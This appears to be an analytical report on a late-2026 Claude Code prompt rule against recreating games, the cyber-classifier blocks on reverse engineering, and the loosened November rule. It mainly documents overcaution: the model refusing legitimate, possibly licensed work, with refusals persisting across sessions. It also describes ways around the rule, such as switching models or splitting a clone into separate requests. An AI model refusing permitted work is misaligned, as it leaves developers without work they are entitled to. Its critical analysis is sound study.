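If the first explanation is right, developers who had read about the rule and checked whether it applied to them were more likely to have their work refused than developers who had never heard of it. VPNLab.io had suggested asking the agent about its instructions, so some people may have triggered a refusal by following that advice.

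The refusals in new sessions need a separate explanation, because a new session doesn't include the earlier conversation. A commenter on the issue suggested that the project's memory or Git history now contained a record of the refusal. (Git records each change to the code, with a short message from whoever made it.) This is plausible because if Claude had saved a note that the project fell under a ban on recreating games, the next session would have started with that note in its context.

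Such a saved note could outweigh the owner's assurance that the work was permitted. According to SpaceMolt, the blog of a game whose developer works with Claude Code, Claude takes written rules more seriously than instructions given in conversation, though that is one team's experience. The note would also remain if the owner switched to a model that didn't receive the October rule.

But the new sessions may have refused without relying on the saved notes. They had the same rule and the same code, presumably full of the original game's unit names and tables, and could have reached the same conclusion independently. The owner could test this by copying the source files into an empty folder, without the notes or the Git history, and repeating an ordinary request. The owner told the commenter they would try to clear the stored material. Constantin's report, published on 1 November, does not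 include a result.

According to the owner, Anthropic's support bot replied that the policy covered all customers and had no exception. This may not have been what Anthropic intended, since Osmani had said that games built from the user's own designs were meant to keep working. An automated answer is also weak evidence of company policy. Support later passed both of the owner's tickets to staff, and the owner filed an appeal.

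### Whether the refusal was justified

The commenter who defended the refusal compared the work to a reverse-engineered port. The comparison is imperfect because a board game has no program to decompile. The owner works from a rulebook and printed pieces, and anyone may reuse the rules.

Copyright can, however, protect the map, the artwork on the counters and the text of the rulebook. A digital version that uses the rules with newly drawn pieces is therefore much safer than one made from scans of the original. The reported facts don't show which kind Conflict Simulations makes, or whether any publisher had given permission. Even without permission, a court might be more lenient about a single private version than about one on sale.

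Board game publishers have their own reasons to want a limit on copying. Didymus-True (2026) explains in *Anthropic cracks down on AI game cloning* that generative AI makes it easier to reproduce a board game's unprotected mechanics digitally and replace the pictures and text, without using the protected material. Both an unwelcome imitator and a programmer making a digital version for one customer benefit from this legal gap.

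The rule stopped a professional whose work might have been lawful, and as far as the account shows, Claude had no way to find out whether it was. Even someone with the complete files would have needed to see the contracts. The case therefore doesn't prove that Claude Code refused lawful work.

### Other reports of refusals

Other developers' cases are less well documented. Tom's Hardware reported on 31 October that many game developers were being refused help with their own projects, and pointed to a wave of issues on the GitHub tracker. Constantin read the issues and also wrote about several developers, some of whom said they had a right to build what Claude refused. The article describes only one refused game project in detail, that of Conflict Simulations. Two other developers in the article were blocked while working on anti-cheat code and a security review, but by Anthropic's cyber safeguards.

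Leong writes that some developers had been refused before Chasm found the instruction. If so, they can't have triggered the refusals by asking about a rule they had read about on X, as the owner of Conflict Simulations may have done. So some refusals probably followed ordinary requests, but without the projects' names or the wording of the requests, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the October rule caused them.

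The best evidence that Claude Code wrongly refused several projects comes from Anthropic. In the post announcing the looser rule, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Osmani wrote that some users had found Claude Code "pushing back on game projects it should have just built". A company has little reason to invent such mistakes, and Osmani had asked users to send in examples, so the post may reflect cases that never became public. It doesn't establish that Conflict Simulations' work was among the projects wrongly refused.

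There is no public count of the legitimate requests that were refused. The number of GitHub issues would be a poor substitute, because it leaves out everyone who reworded the request or moved to another tool, and includes people whom the cyber safeguards had blocked. Anthropic could estimate the number by running a sample of game requests with and without the two sentences and having people review the differences. It published an estimate of affected traffic for the silent limit on Fable 5, but not for this rule.

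### Ordinary requests that name a game

The wording could also cover much work that nobody has reported as refused. TechWolf's *build a game*, a beginners' exercise for Claude Code, suggests "a Wordle clone where every word is a meeting type at our company" and a version of *Flappy Bird* with the chief executive's coffee mug as the bird and calendar invitations as the pipes. Both are office jokes, but each would also mean recreating a specific existing game with different content.

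Experienced programmers refer to existing games in much the same way. On 20 October, about a week before the rule, Willison published *Battle Drones* and called it "a *Command & Conquer* style RTS" (a real-time strategy game, in which players build bases and command armies without taking turns). Mentioning *Command & Conquer* gives other people a rough idea of what to expect, and it does the same for Claude when used in a request.

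By then, many people were making such requests. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) describes four enjoyable games that Willison made in a few weeks without looking at the code. He had also met several people with similar experiences at a conference that weekend. He credits Opus 5.5 with better 3D modelling, music and game design. The October rule therefore applied to the same model that was attracting people to make their own games.

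### Why the rule misfires

A user who names an existing game in a request may want a copy of it or may be using the title to describe a genre. The request alone doesn't show which, and often none of the new game exists yet. "Make something like *Tetris*" could lead to a falling-block game with new pieces and a new goal, or to a close copy like the one that lost Xio its case. If the model refuses at once, there is no chance to find out which one the user wanted.

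A limit on copying "existing" games causes trouble for developers who already have a game on sale. Suppose a studio asks Claude Code to rebuild the inventory screen of its own released game in a newer engine. The model may recognise the title from its training or find it on the web, and conclude that the project recreates an existing game. This is more likely if the game is well known. If a two-person team has shown its prototype only in a short video, the model may not recognise it and may help a stranger copy it. The rule could therefore lead Claude Code to refuse an established studio's work on its own game but help clone a game by a small team, which has more to lose.

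Proof of ownership doesn't solve this inside a coding session. A developer can put a contract in the project folder for Claude to read, but a cloner can do the same with a forged one. If Claude accepts any plausible document, it will stop very few dishonest users, but if it accepts none, the real owner has no way to continue. A human reviewer could call the publisher named in the contract, but a coding agent in the middle of a job normally can't.

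The form of the instruction may have made matters worse. According to Willison's notes on how Anthropic develops Claude Code, lists of things not to do can lower the quality of the latest models' work. The October rule isn't an exact match, since it began with a permission and contained only one prohibition. But the malware reminder in April had already shown that a model can apply a short prohibition far more widely than its author meant.

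A long project also gives Claude many chances to make this mistake, because the rule is present each time it decides what to do next. Claude might help with a wargame's map and movement on Monday, then refuse on Thursday when it opens a file named after the published game. By then, the developer may have promised a client a delivery date.

### How a low error rate can block many honest projects

A rule against clones can block more honest projects than clones when clones are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start 10,000 game projects in Claude Code in a week and 100 of them are clones. If the model refuses 90% of the clones and 2% of the honest projects, it stops 90 clones and wrongly refuses 198 honest projects.

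| Invented example | Refused | Built | Total |
| - | - | - | - |
| Clones | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest projects | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The model correctly accepts about 98% of the honest projects, but more than two-thirds of its 288 refusals are mistakes. Honest projects are so much more common than clones that the 2% or so refused by mistake outnumber the clones refused, even though the model refuses nearly all clones.

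The result depends heavily on how common clones are. With the same error rates, the model would refuse equal numbers of clones and honest projects if about 2.2% of the projects were clones. At 10%, it would refuse 900 clones and 180 honest projects, which many people would find acceptable.

Nobody has published the share of clones. Axios found in August that many of the playable demos on X resembled shooters such as *Call of Duty* and *Counter-Strike*, some with joke titles like "Modern Claudefare". That suggests the share could be well above 1%, but recognisable games get more attention on social media, and resembling a popular shooter doesn't make a game a clone. Willison's experience suggests there are many original games, though he and the people he met at a conference aren't typical users either.

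An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Someone designing a new puzzle game might almost never be refused, while a company that converts published board games could be refused on every project. A 2% error rate would be a minor nuisance if it were spread evenly over everyone's work, but the same average could mean that Conflict Simulations can't use Claude Code for its main business.

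### Verification, a narrower rule and appeals

The owner of Conflict Simulations asked Anthropic for a way to verify professionals. The model can't check ownership, but staff could do so by looking at contracts outside the coding session. Anthropic already verifies some users for security and life-science work, so it wouldn't have to invent the procedure. It could probably also leave the two sentences out of a verified customer's prompt, since it can send different text to different users.

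Verification works less well for people without paperwork, such as a student who wants to remake a game from school. It has to cover the project as well as the person, because a studio that owns one game could use its verified account to copy another. The owner of Conflict Simulations might not pass, because Anthropic could require a publisher's licence rather than proof that the clients had bought the board games.

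The owner also wanted Anthropic to aim the rule at actual copyright infringement. That would match the reason Osmani gave for the rule, and in principle it would allow projects that reuse only a game's rules. But Claude would have to decide what counts as infringement, and courts disagree about that. It would be more workable to limit the prohibition to other people's games, as Osmani's description did, and have Claude ask who owns the game when that isn't clear.

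Users could lie in reply, and an extortionist presumably would. But many hobbyists are open about what they are copying, sometimes naming it in the title, so a rule that relied on honest answers would still affect them. It would stop fewer determined cloners than the October rule, but they could use another company's model anyway. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a rule that Osmani described as steering Claude away from copying, because it would let developers work on their own games.

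An appeal helps only after the work has stopped, and a contractor with a deadline may not be able to wait. In the Conflict Simulations case, the first answer came from a bot that said there were no exceptions. Osmani's request for examples was a better start, because he worked on the product and each example of a mistaken refusal could help Anthropic improve the wording. It is not known whether the owner of Conflict Simulations sent him the case. But one employee replying on X can't handle appeals for a product with so many users.

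People can appeal a refusal more effectively when they know the reason for it. Anthropic had accepted this in June, when it replaced the silent limit on Fable 5 with a visible one. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." It also promised that flagged API requests would return a reason for the refusal.

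That is harder to guarantee for a prompt rule, because no separate program detects when the rule has applied. Anthropic could still have added a third sentence telling Claude to name the rule when refusing and say where the user could appeal. This would not have prevented false positives, but developers could have reported them without first learning about the rule from a stranger on X.

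## Refusals of reverse-engineering tasks by Claude Opus 5.5

Users of Claude Code had been reporting blocked reverse-engineering work since September, weeks before the October rule on games. Many of these jobs involved smart TVs, a 3D printer and other devices rather than games, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards probably caused most of the blocks. When the rule became public, some news reports treated it and the earlier blocks as a single crackdown.

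### Reports from October and early November

Many complaints came from people using Reverse Engineer Anything (REA), an add-on that lets Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex examine finished programs. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes people who had put new operating systems on their smart TVs or revived internet-connected devices that manufacturers had abandoned. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites several reports of false alarms on Claude Code's GitHub tracker. One user was analysing a network driver for their own 3D printer, and another was examining an old game with Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering tool.

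The complaints spread through a Reddit thread on 21 October. According to IT之家's *不能逆向一切了？* (2026), several users wrote that Opus 5.5 stopped partway through an answer when they asked it to reverse engineer anything protected as intellectual property. One had received a message that a safety check had ended the answer. A minority doubted that anything had changed and thought the classifier had always been oversensitive, so that getting an answer was a matter of luck. On 24 October, Parzl's *KI-Rückschlag* (2026) reported complaints that the model had suddenly become much worse at programming projects, mainly browser versions of older games.

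On 31 October, Tom's Hardware covered the blocks and the October rule in one article. It reported that Claude was blocking "innocuous" reverse engineering, including work with REA, and its headline also mentioned "basic troubleshooting tasks". The next day, Constantin described the cases of two game developers, one working on anti-cheat code and the other reviewing the security of their own game. In early November, someone wrote on REA's Discord server that "Claude is refusing to decompile anything", and several others replied that they had the same problem.

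### What the cyber safeguards cover

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives three examples of requests that the cyber classifiers on Opus 5.5 may flag: exploit generation (writing code that takes advantage of a security flaw), penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission), and binary-based vulnerability scanning (searching a compiled program for flaws). Users can still have Opus 5.5 look for vulnerabilities in source code.

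Reverse engineering in general is not among the examples. It has uses outside security, so Cornelißen goes too far in considering vulnerability analysis of finished programs to be the core of it. Somebody writing a printer driver, for instance, needs to know how the printer communicates and may not care about its security. But vulnerability analysis and driver writing both begin with taking a program apart and working out what its functions do, so a classifier can easily mistake one for the other. Anti-cheat code poses a similar problem, since it has to recognise the methods that cheaters use to tamper with a running game.

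The classifier also can't determine who owns the device or program. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's usage policy does not rule out security research on a person's own systems, but a request to analyse a TV's software looks much the same whoever owns the TV.

The classifiers can act before or during an answer. Claude Code then normally shows a notice and switches the session to Opus 4.8. Users can set Claude Code to ask first. If it can't switch, for example because a company doesn't allow its staff to use Opus 4.8, the request ends in a refusal. Anthropic calls the switch "expected routing" for security work and says it does not count against the user's account.

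When a flagged request switches a session from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 keeps that request's effort level, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. The default is medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Opus 4.8, so a switched session may get worse results than one that started on Opus 4.8. Someone who missed the notice of the switch could conclude that Opus 5.5 itself had gotten worse. This may explain some of the complaints that Parzl reported.

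### Wider access for professionals

People whose security work sets off the classifiers can apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
| - | - | - | - |
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming suspected vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
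| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, as a test | Organisations | None |

Applicants describe their work in an online portal and prove who they are. An individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their business registration, and those applying for Red Team Access also need evidence of their testing work, such as professional certifications. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

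By default, approval covers only work on the applicant's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent research such as bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a separate approval. Anthropic keeps users' data to monitor for misuse, with a few exceptions. It prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and warns that approved users may still encounter blocks on permitted work.

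The developer of the anti-cheat code might qualify for Defense Access, which Anthropic also recommends for developers who do "security-adjacent work". A hobbyist porting an old game probably wouldn't, because the program is for security work. Defense Access would not have helped Conflict Simulations either, since approval changes only the cyber safeguards.

Anthropic's help page on model switching says the program does not include Opus 5.5, but the program's own page has included the model since early October. The help page is probably out of date. If so, security professionals had no approved way to loosen the safeguards on Opus 5.5 for its first two weeks.

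### Telling the two kinds of refusal apart

A classifier block normally comes with a notice of the switch to Opus 4.8, while a refusal under the October rule is an ordinary reply from Opus 5.5. The reply may also cite an instruction against reproducing games, as it did for Conflict Simulations. Developers who send requests directly to Anthropic's servers can tell the two apart more clearly. According to Anthropic's guide to Fable 5, a classifier block and a refusal by the model both return the result "refusal", but a block also includes a field naming the classifier.

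The subject and date of a request also help to show whether the rule was the cause. The rule was about games, so it probably doesn't explain a refusal to analyse a printer driver, and it can't explain a block from before Anthropic added it. An ordinary refusal on a game project after 27 October is harder to classify, because the model's training may also lead it to decline a request. The system prompt stored in the session transcript can show whether the rule was present, but not whether it caused the refusal.

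| Blocked work | Reported by | Message the user saw | Probable cause |
| - | - | - | - |
| Reverse engineering of protected software, 21 October | IT之家 | A safety check had ended the answer midway | Classifier |
| Reverse engineering in Claude Code | Koebler | A reference to "safety checks" | Classifier |
| Driver for the user's own 3D printer | Cornelißen | Not known | Classifier |
| Old game examined with Ghidra | Cornelißen | Not known | Probably a classifier |
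| Anti-cheat code for the developer's own game | Constantin | Not known | Classifier |
| Security review of the developer's own game | Constantin | Not known | Classifier |
| Browser versions of older games, by 24 October | Parzl | Not known | Doubtful, but too early for the rule |
| Decompiling "anything", early November | Koebler | Not known | Doubtful |
| Basic troubleshooting | Tom's Hardware | Not known | Doubtful |

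Constantin attributed both game developers' blocks to the cyber safeguards, calling them "a separate kind of block". Cornelißen also blames a classifier in the case of the game examined with Ghidra, but gives no exact date, so the October rule could have been the cause instead. The Discord complaint came after the rule, and "refusing" could describe either kind of refusal, but a classifier is more likely because REA's users often worked on household devices. The troubleshooting reports contain too little detail to tell which kind of refusal they describe.

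### Whether the October rule was connected

Tom's Hardware's first article said in its headline that Claude blocked "video game cloning and reverse-engineering", and in its text that the blocked reverse engineering "may be linked" to the rule on games. Leong also described a single set of restrictions on cloning, reverse-engineering or recreating games. Tom's Hardware listed cloning and reverse engineering separately in the headline of its 2 November article, but the text still said Anthropic's move against cloning "possibly" covered reverse engineering. According to Constantin, the site also said the timing may be a coincidence.

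Most of the evidence suggests that the blocks were separate from the rule. They began before it, affected work unrelated to games, and often came with signs of a classifier. Osmani confirmed only two sentences about recreating someone else's game.

OpenAI's customers, to whom Anthropic's rule did not apply, had similar trouble in the same weeks. Koebler reports that OpenAI banned a user who reverse engineered Samsung TVs and restricted other users' accounts. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on 26 October that such blocks were "mostly accidental" and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. Security filters can therefore cause these blocks by accident, even without a rule on games.

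The refusals may still share a motive. IT之家 notes that Anthropic updated several Claude products on 21 October, the day of the Reddit thread, and suggests that the company may have quietly limited Opus 5.5 after people used Claude to port games, copy Adobe and Microsoft programs, and change the software that controls a Samsung TV's microphone. Koebler also sees a deliberate policy, in which big AI companies protect other big companies from their own users. Anthropic could have tightened a classifier without announcing it, but has not confirmed doing so. The Reddit users' claim that Opus 5.5 refused anything protected as intellectual property is weak evidence, because copyright protects almost all commercial software.

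Complaints could also have increased without any change in October. Opus 5.5 had become the default model on 22 September, with a wider safety margin in its cyber safeguards. REA then encouraged more people to try work that a classifier could mistake for an attack. This explanation fits the view of the Reddit minority, but it accounts less well for users whose work had gone smoothly and then suddenly stopped.

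### False positives since April

Security researchers had made similar complaints in April. PiunikaWeb reported that Claude Code had begun blocking exploit development and vulnerability analysis that had worked days earlier. Users saw an error message saying that their request had triggered restrictions on "violative cyber content". Claude Code could also reject a harmless follow-up if it had flagged something earlier in the conversation. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes running into the new restrictions after asking for interesting patterns in the settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically.

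Tim Becker, one of the blocked researchers, argued that serious attackers run models on their own computers, so the restrictions mostly affect people defending systems. His objection is fair if the attackers' models are about as good as Claude, but weaker if Claude is much better at finding or exploiting flaws. On every cyber test Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1, a model offered to security professionals through the verification program.

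Anthropic deliberately sets a classifier's boundary to also catch some harmless and low-risk requests close to the dangerous ones. It calls this area a "safety margin" and explains that a wider margin causes more false positives but gives more assurance that harmful requests won't get through. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic widened the margin to protect against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards.

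The width of the margin can greatly affect how often the classifiers intervene. In July, Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85 percent less often than those on Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek. Opus 5.5 has the same blocking policy as Opus 5, but its wider margin probably means that more harmless requests set off the classifiers. People who moved from Opus 5 could therefore have had more work blocked.

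Anthropic has not published a false-positive rate for the cyber classifiers on Opus 5.5, but its billing rules suggest that false positives are more common for cyber requests than in some other categories. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before an answer begins if they concern biology, frontier model development or the extraction of Claude's reasoning, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. Cyber requests blocked at that stage are free. If a block comes partway through an answer, as in the Reddit thread, Anthropic charges for the part already produced.

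Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. In an October version of the verification program's page, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. It later shortened the target for Defense Access to two days, close to the two business days it had promised in July in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

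By 11 November, little seems to have changed for hobbyists using Opus 5.5. Cornelißen had found no reply from Anthropic specifically about reverse engineering. When it announced Fable 5.2 two days earlier, Anthropic still named penetration testing, exploit generation and vulnerability analysis of finished programs as the work its safeguards would affect.

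## The looser rule of November 2026

Anthropic loosened the October rule about a week after adding it. Osmani announced the change on X on 4 November Beijing time (3 November in California), according to 凤凰网's *Claude Code 2.1.317放宽游戏开发限制* (2026), a Chinese news report from that afternoon.

### What Osmani announced

Osmani admitted that the rule had been too broad and had stopped projects Claude Code should have built. According to 凤凰网, developers were annoyed that Claude Code could refuse a job just because they mentioned an existing game to explain how a new one should play. The October rule did not forbid such mentions, so the model had apparently taken a game's title in a request as a sign that the user wanted a copy.

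Under the revision, users may name an existing game and refer to its mechanics, and Claude should build an original game of that type. If a user explicitly asks for a copy, Claude still refuses to make it but now suggests a game that offers a similar experience.

Tom's Hardware emphasized the second change in its report on 5 November, but the first probably matters to more people. A developer who asks for something "like *Candy Crush*" often doesn't want a copy, and so doesn't need an alternative to one.

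Tom's Hardware also wrote that Anthropic previously had to "completely block" both cloning and reverse engineering games. But most of the reverse-engineering blocks probably came from the cyber safeguards, which the reported changes don't affect. So a hobbyist whose work on an old game set off a classifier in October had no reason to expect a different result in November.

Osmani said Anthropic wanted Claude to help developers as much as possible with original games, while protecting existing developers from people who use AI to copy their work. He again asked developers to report when Claude wrongly refused to work on their own games, and said the company would keep refining the limits.

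Some players had only just heard of the October rule when Anthropic changed it. *Claude Code ya no te va a recrear un juego que existe* (Morri, 2026) explained it to Spanish-speaking readers on 2 November, about a day before the change. Anyone who finds such an article later may think the October rule still applies, and they won't learn otherwise from Anthropic's changelog.

### Delivery in version 2.1.317

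According to 凤凰网, the change came in version 2.1.317 of Claude Code. The October rule reportedly came through a server-side flag, which doesn't need a new version, so Anthropic may have moved the text into the program. Or it may have kept using the flag and sent the new text only to recent versions.

If the text is now part of the program, users can no longer remove it by blocking the flags, even with the switch that Anthropic added on 6 November. People who use Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry probably never received the October rule, but they could have received this one. A developer on an older version might still have had the October wording, unless Anthropic had also withdrawn it from its servers.

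### The two versions compared

Nobody seems to have published the new sentences, so the comparison below relies on press accounts of Osmani's post. The table gives one interpretation of how both versions apply to six requests, which nobody is known to have tested.

| Request | October rule | November revision |
| - | - | - |
| "Clone *Stardew Valley*" | Refuse | Refuse, and offer an original farming game |
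| "Clone *Stardew Valley* but give it a new name" | Refuse | Probably refuse, and offer an original farming game |
| "Make a farming game with seasons, like *Stardew Valley*" | Build, but Claude Code may have refused some requests like this | Build |
| A digital version of a client's board wargame, under the publisher's licence | Refuse if read literally | Probably refuse, and offer an original wargame |
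| A port of the user's own old game | Unclear, because both sentences apply | Probably build |
| A mod that adds a character to *Elden Ring* | Unclear | Unclear |

An open request for a copy gets the same answer under both versions, apart from the offer. Disguised copies are harder to judge. Under the October rule, giving the game a new name or calling it original made no difference, but it isn't known whether Anthropic kept that part. A user might never say "copy" but ask for the crops, the village, the festivals and the mine, each "as in *Stardew Valley*". Each reference is now acceptable on its own, even though together they describe a clone. If Anthropic dropped the warning about disguises, this kind of copying has become easier.

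The revision doesn't seem to help licensed work. Constantin had summarized the developers' complaint as a block on commissioned work "with no exemption", and 凤凰网's account of the revision doesn't mention one. A request to make a digital version of a particular wargame for a paying client is still a request for a copy.

Developers who port their own games have more reason for optimism. Osmani asked for examples of wrongly refused work on developers' own games, so Anthropic evidently regards those refusals as mistakes. But he made the same request in October, so it doesn't show that the new wording protects such work.

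Claude would probably still refuse to make a fan port of someone else's game, because a port reproduces that game on another machine. The alternative, an original game in the same genre, is of little use, since someone who wants to play *Bloodborne* on a PC is unlikely to be happy with a different game about hunting monsters in a gothic city. Mods fit the revised rule as poorly as they fitted the old one, and an original game can't replace them either.

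The revision is closer to US copyright law than the October rule because it explicitly lets people reuse a game's mechanics. But it would also seem to allow a request for a game that plays like *Triple Town*, with yetis and snow instead of bears and grass, even though a court let the claim against *Yeti Town* go ahead. To be safe, Claude would have to change more than the user asked it to.

The revision may also disappoint small studios that hoped Anthropic would protect their ideas. Under the new rule, anyone can openly cite the mechanic of Holmér's rotating *Tetris* and ask for an original game that uses it. Copyright probably wouldn't prevent this either, so Anthropic would have had to go beyond the law to protect those ideas.

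Claude still has to judge whether a user wants a copy. According to 凤凰网, AI tools have yet to solve the problem of distinguishing between borrowing a game's mechanics and copying the game. Anthropic has reduced the harm from mistakes by having Claude offer an alternative when it refuses.

### Refusing and redirecting

When Claude redirects, it still refuses to copy the game but proposes a task it will do, so the user doesn't have to guess which request it would accept, as they would after a simple refusal. How much that helps depends on why the user wanted the game.

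The offer is a clear improvement for someone who has no permission and just wants to play something. A person who asks for *Tetris* to pass the time on a train may be satisfied with another falling-block game. If so, they lose a minute, and Claude hasn't copied anything.

Under the November rule, someone who clones games commercially gets a working game of the right type, which they can then turn into a copy step by step. But they could already have asked for such a game under the October rule.

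Users who have permission to copy a game gain the least. A contractor who owes a client a particular wargame can't deliver a different one instead. The offer at least shows that Claude objects to the copying, so the contractor can reply that the publisher has agreed to it. Whether that reply makes a difference depends on wording that nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published.

Redirecting could even be worse than refusing if Claude is working unattended. If nobody is there to answer its offer, Claude may stop or go ahead with its own proposal. In a licensed wargame, it might change the unit names or movement rules to make the game more "original", and the developer might not notice until a client complained. There are no reports of this happening, but the new wording would need to tell Claude to wait for the user's decision.

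When the cyber safeguards block a request, an older model normally does the job the user asked for, whereas under the rule on games the same model offers to do a different one. On 30 October, Anthropic extended the cyber fallback to some customers whose settings had previously caused flagged requests to be refused. A legitimate user may get a weaker answer but can still finish the work.

Claude Code's message about a cyber block also mentions the Cyber Verification Program, while game developers could only write to Osmani.

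### From the revision to early December

It is unclear how far refusals fell after the revision, because nobody seems to have counted them since or compared the two versions on the same requests. An outsider could make this comparison fairly easily, because Chasm published the October text and users can find the current prompt in their own transcripts. The test would need requests that mention a game as a reference, requests for an outright copy, and requests for licensed projects, each repeated several times because the model doesn't always give the same answer.

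One developer's experience is mildly encouraging. In *Seven Tricks for Making Better Action Games with Claude Opus 5.5*, abagames wrote on 21 November that a person can make a game just by saying "make a game like this" and then asking for changes. The revision was meant to allow this sort of request, but the phrase doesn't name a game, and the post is about making action games feel better to play. The instructions in abagames's public collection tell the agent to work from the user's brief or, if the idea is still open, to draw two constraints from a list. The October rule would have permitted most games that start that way.

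Issue 106167, the complaint from the owner of Conflict Simulations, seems to have had no public outcome by early December. The revision probably did not settle it, since Anthropic is not known to have offered the verification or narrower rule the owner had asked for. Conflict Simulations may have resumed its work anyway, for instance if the owner cleared the project's saved notes.

The rule may not apply to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to Claude Code on 9 November as the default model in the Fable line. There is nothing about games in the changelog entry. The reports describe both versions of the rule as part of the prompt for Opus 5.5, and Claude Code can use different instructions for different models, so Fable 5.2 may have the same rule, another one or none. If it has none, anyone with access to Fable can avoid the rule by switching models. Pro and Max subscribers who had chosen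 Fable 5.1 may also have come under a different rule without knowing it, because Claude Code immediately moved them to the new model.

Parreno had expected other AI companies to follow Anthropic, but by early December no rival seems to have announced a similar rule for its coding tool. That is only weak evidence that none exists, since Anthropic had not announced the October rule either.
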